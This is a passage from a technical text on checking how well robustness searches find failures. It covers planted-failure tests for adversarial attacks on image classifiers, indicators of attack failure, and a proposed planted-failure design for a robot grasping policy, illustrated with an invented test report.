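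Some reported violations fail this check. In the 2026 report, it confirmed none of the 20 that Part-X had claimed for two requirements on an engine's fuel control. FalCAuN samples signals only at intervals, so some of its violations disappear when the program also checks the times between samples. Sometimes the check wrongly rejected a tool's result. One requirement allows throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, and ARIsTEO had used values just under the limit, but the exported file rounded them to exactly 61.2 and the program rejected them.

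A robot tester can avoid such disputes by saving each scenario at full precision, along with the random seeds and simulator version. A second program should then confirm that the scenario belongs to Φ and that the policy fails in it. This check catches falsely reported failures, but to measure how many failures a search misses, the tester also needs failures whose locations are already known.

### Planted failures in classifiers

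A planted failure is one that the tester puts into a model to see whether the search finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They compare a claim of robustness to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing out a flawed step, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, showing that an attack is too weak is enough to reject the evidence for a defense, even if nobody has broken the defense.

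Most classifiers consist of many layers that turn a picture into a list of features, followed by one last layer that turns the features into an answer. The test keeps the feature layers, which usually contain whatever makes the defense hard to attack, and replaces the last one:

1. Take a picture and make many slightly altered copies. Some lie well inside the perturbation bound, and one or more lie exactly on it.
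2. Compute the features of every copy.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "0" for the original and the inner copies and "1" for the copies on the bound. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Run the developers' attack on the new classifier, starting from the original picture.

Every copy on the bound is now an adversarial example, because it is within the permitted distance and gets a different answer from the original. An attack that finds none has therefore missed one that exists. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

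Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses for which a stronger attack was available. In eleven cases, the developers' original attack failed the test. One of these attacks found the planted example for only 4% of pictures. They traced this low score to a bug in the evaluation code, which let part of the network keep adjusting during the attack. When they fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example for every picture, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

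Defenses that detect and reject suspicious pictures need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example is one that the detector accepts. But the detector may accept nearly everything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The second version therefore requires the attack to find a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack on one such defense scored 26% and 63% on the two versions because it ignored the detector. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

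Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to push the classifier away from its predicted answer instead of the correct one, so it could correct the mistake on pictures that the classifier already got wrong. The test cannot detect this flaw because its new classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random sampling found more than 75% of them.

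The main thing to get right is the test's difficulty. Moving the boundary between the two answers closer to the planted example makes the example harder to find, because there is less room around it. Three attacks had left one defense's accuracy at 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test got harder, the two weaker attacks began to fail, while the strongest still succeeded every time. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The tester then compares the attack with random sampling that uses about as many queries, and if the two do about equally well, the attack is weak.

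A test can also be too hard. Four of the improved attacks scored below 95% even though they had broken the defenses they targeted. A low score therefore shows that an attack could be better, but the attack may still be able to find something.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues check the record of the attack for problems instead of changing the model. They define six indicators of these problems, most of which have a fairly direct equivalent for robots.

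| Indicator | Sign in a classifier attack | Equivalent in a robot search |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Nearly all scores are tied |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the picture alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Repeated rollouts of one scenario give very different scores |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that isn't one | The log contains a failure that the final result leaves out |
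| Incomplete optimization | The best loss is still improving at the end | The highest score is still rising at the end |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | The policy fails in a simplified simulator but not in the full one |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a bound | The search fails even over much wider ranges |

Silent success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't report it, is the easiest problem to fix. PGD in four widely used software packages returned the last picture it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Against one defense, the attack had found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the pictures. A robot search can make the same mistake if it reports only the average score of its last batch, so the tester should check every rollout in the log.

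The indicators take little extra computation, because most of them use data that the search has already produced. However, they don't measure the size of an error. The attack without a bound failed on some pictures for all six robust models that Pintor and colleagues took from recent research. They conclude that the published figures are unreliable, but the failures don't show how large the errors are. They also warn that a stronger attack may exist even if no indicator detects a problem.

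### Planting failures in a robot policy

None of the retraining studies described earlier tested its search with planted failures, so the design here is a proposal based on the classifier test. The engineers make copies of π₁ and give each one a failure in a known region of Φ.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | A program takes over the robot's actions whenever φ is in the region | The score gives no warning near the region |
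| Fading error | A program adds an error to the actions that grows toward the region's center | The engineers decide how much the score helps the search |
| Altered last layers | The engineers train only the policy's last layers to fail in the region | The error can spread to other scenarios |
| Incomplete repair | The engineers leave one type of failure out of the retraining | The training search has already found this type |

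Altering the last layers is closest to what Zimmermann and colleagues did, but a fading error is easier to control. If d is the distance from φ to the center of the region and r is the region's radius, the program can shift the gripper sideways by

A · max(0, 1 − d/r)

With A = 4 cm, the gripper is 4 cm off at the center and 2 cm off halfway out. If the robot can grasp the bowl with an error of up to 1 cm, it fails anywhere in the inner three quarters of the radius. Outside that region, a score that measures grasp accuracy gets worse as the search approaches it, but a score that counts only failures does not change.

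The test then has five steps.

1. Choose 20 regions at random, without telling the person who runs the search where they are. Some should be far from the repaired scenarios.
2. Plant one failure in each of 20 copies of π₁.
3. Run each copy about 30 times at the center of its region, and run π₁ there as well. The copy should fail and π₁ should succeed, which also shows that the failure is avoidable.
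4. Run the fresh search on every copy with exactly the settings used on π₁.
5. Count the planted failures found, and compare the number with random sampling.

At 3,200 rollouts per search, step 4 takes 64,000 rollouts. Planting all 20 failures in one copy would take only 3,200, but the search might find one region and use its remaining rollouts there, so the test would understate the search's ability to find failures.

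If the search finds 12 of the 20, its detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. Even finding all 20 would leave an interval of 83% to 100%.

Whether 60% is good depends on the size of the failure regions. If a copy fails whenever the bowl's two coordinates and the brightness are each in a particular tenth of their range, its failures fill 0.1% of Φ. Random sampling with 800 scenarios finds about 55% of such regions, and 20 trials are too few to distinguish that from a directed search that finds 60%. If the regions fill only 0.01% of Φ, random sampling finds about 8% of them, so 60% is a good result.

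The detection rate also shows how much a clean search should change the engineers' minds. Suppose they think there is an even chance that π₁ still has a failure about as hard to find as the planted ones. If the search detects a share q of such failures, the chance that one remains after a clean search is

(1 − q) / (2 − q)

With q = 60%, the chance falls from 50% to 29%. Over the confidence interval for q, it falls to between 16% and 39%. A second clean search would reduce it further only if the two searches miss different things. To find out, the tester can run the search again on the eight copies where it found nothing. If the search misses all eight again, those copies may have something in common, such as dim light, and more searches of the same kind won't help.

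Real failures may be harder to find than planted ones. Engineers tend to plant compact regions where the policy fails every time, while a real weakness may be a thin strip of Φ where the policy fails on 30% of runs. They can only plant failures they have thought of, in parameters that the search already varies. A fading error also gives the search a slope to follow, while a real failure may begin abruptly. The 60% is therefore probably too optimistic for real failures. With a switch, the estimate can instead be too pessimistic, because real failures often have slow or clumsy successes near them and a switch does not. Planting failures in several ways gives a better idea of the range.

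### A worked test report

The following report is invented. Engineers have retrained a policy on the bowl task. The score is the share of four rollouts that fail, and the threshold J* is 0.5. The training search and the fresh search both use CMA-ES, with 800 scenarios per search. The first page gives the main results.

| Measurement | π₀ | π₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the default scenes | 96.0% | 99.4% |
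| Success in the scenarios used for retraining | 31% | 99% |
| Scenarios in the search that reached J* | 187 | 0 |
| Highest score in the search | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The engineers also ran a new search of π₁ with twice the rollout budget, and the highest score was still 0.25. The search found many failures in the old policy but none in π₁ with either budget. On the first page, the engineers conclude that π₁ passes.

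The second page describes the search itself.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Scenarios that scored exactly 0 | 776 of 800 |
| Batches in which all eight scenarios scored 0 | 78 of 100 |
| Dimmest light that the search tried | 82% of normal, although Φ goes down to 40% |
| Planted failures found by CMA-ES | 3 of 20 |
| Planted failures found by random sampling with 800 scenarios | 11 of 20 |
| Failures in 3,200 random scenarios, one rollout each | 41 |
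| Scenarios among those 41 that failed at least half of 20 reruns | 9 |

The search stalled because it started near the default scene, where π₁ fails in less than 1% of rollouts. Nearly all the scores were tied, so CMA-ES had nothing to guide it. Doubling the budget added more scenarios from the same part of Φ. The check on π₀ didn't reveal the problem because π₀ has many failures near the default scene, and these guided the search.

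Random sampling used 4,020 rollouts, including the reruns, compared with 6,400 for the doubled search. All nine scenarios it confirmed have light below 52% of normal and the bowl near the left edge of the table. In most of them, π₁ failed about 18 of the 20 reruns. This failure rate is far above J*, so π₁ is not robust over Φ.

The engineers then ran π₀ in the same nine scenarios, and it failed in eight, so the retraining did not create most of these failures. The training search had also missed them, because it found so many others closer to the default scene.

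For the next search, the engineers start CMA-ES from 20 points spread across Φ and score each rollout by how far the gripper was from the bowl when it closed. With the same number of rollouts, this search finds 16 of the 20 planted failures and reaches the dim scenes on the left of the table. The engineers change the verdict on π₁ from pass to fail and add the new failures to the training set.
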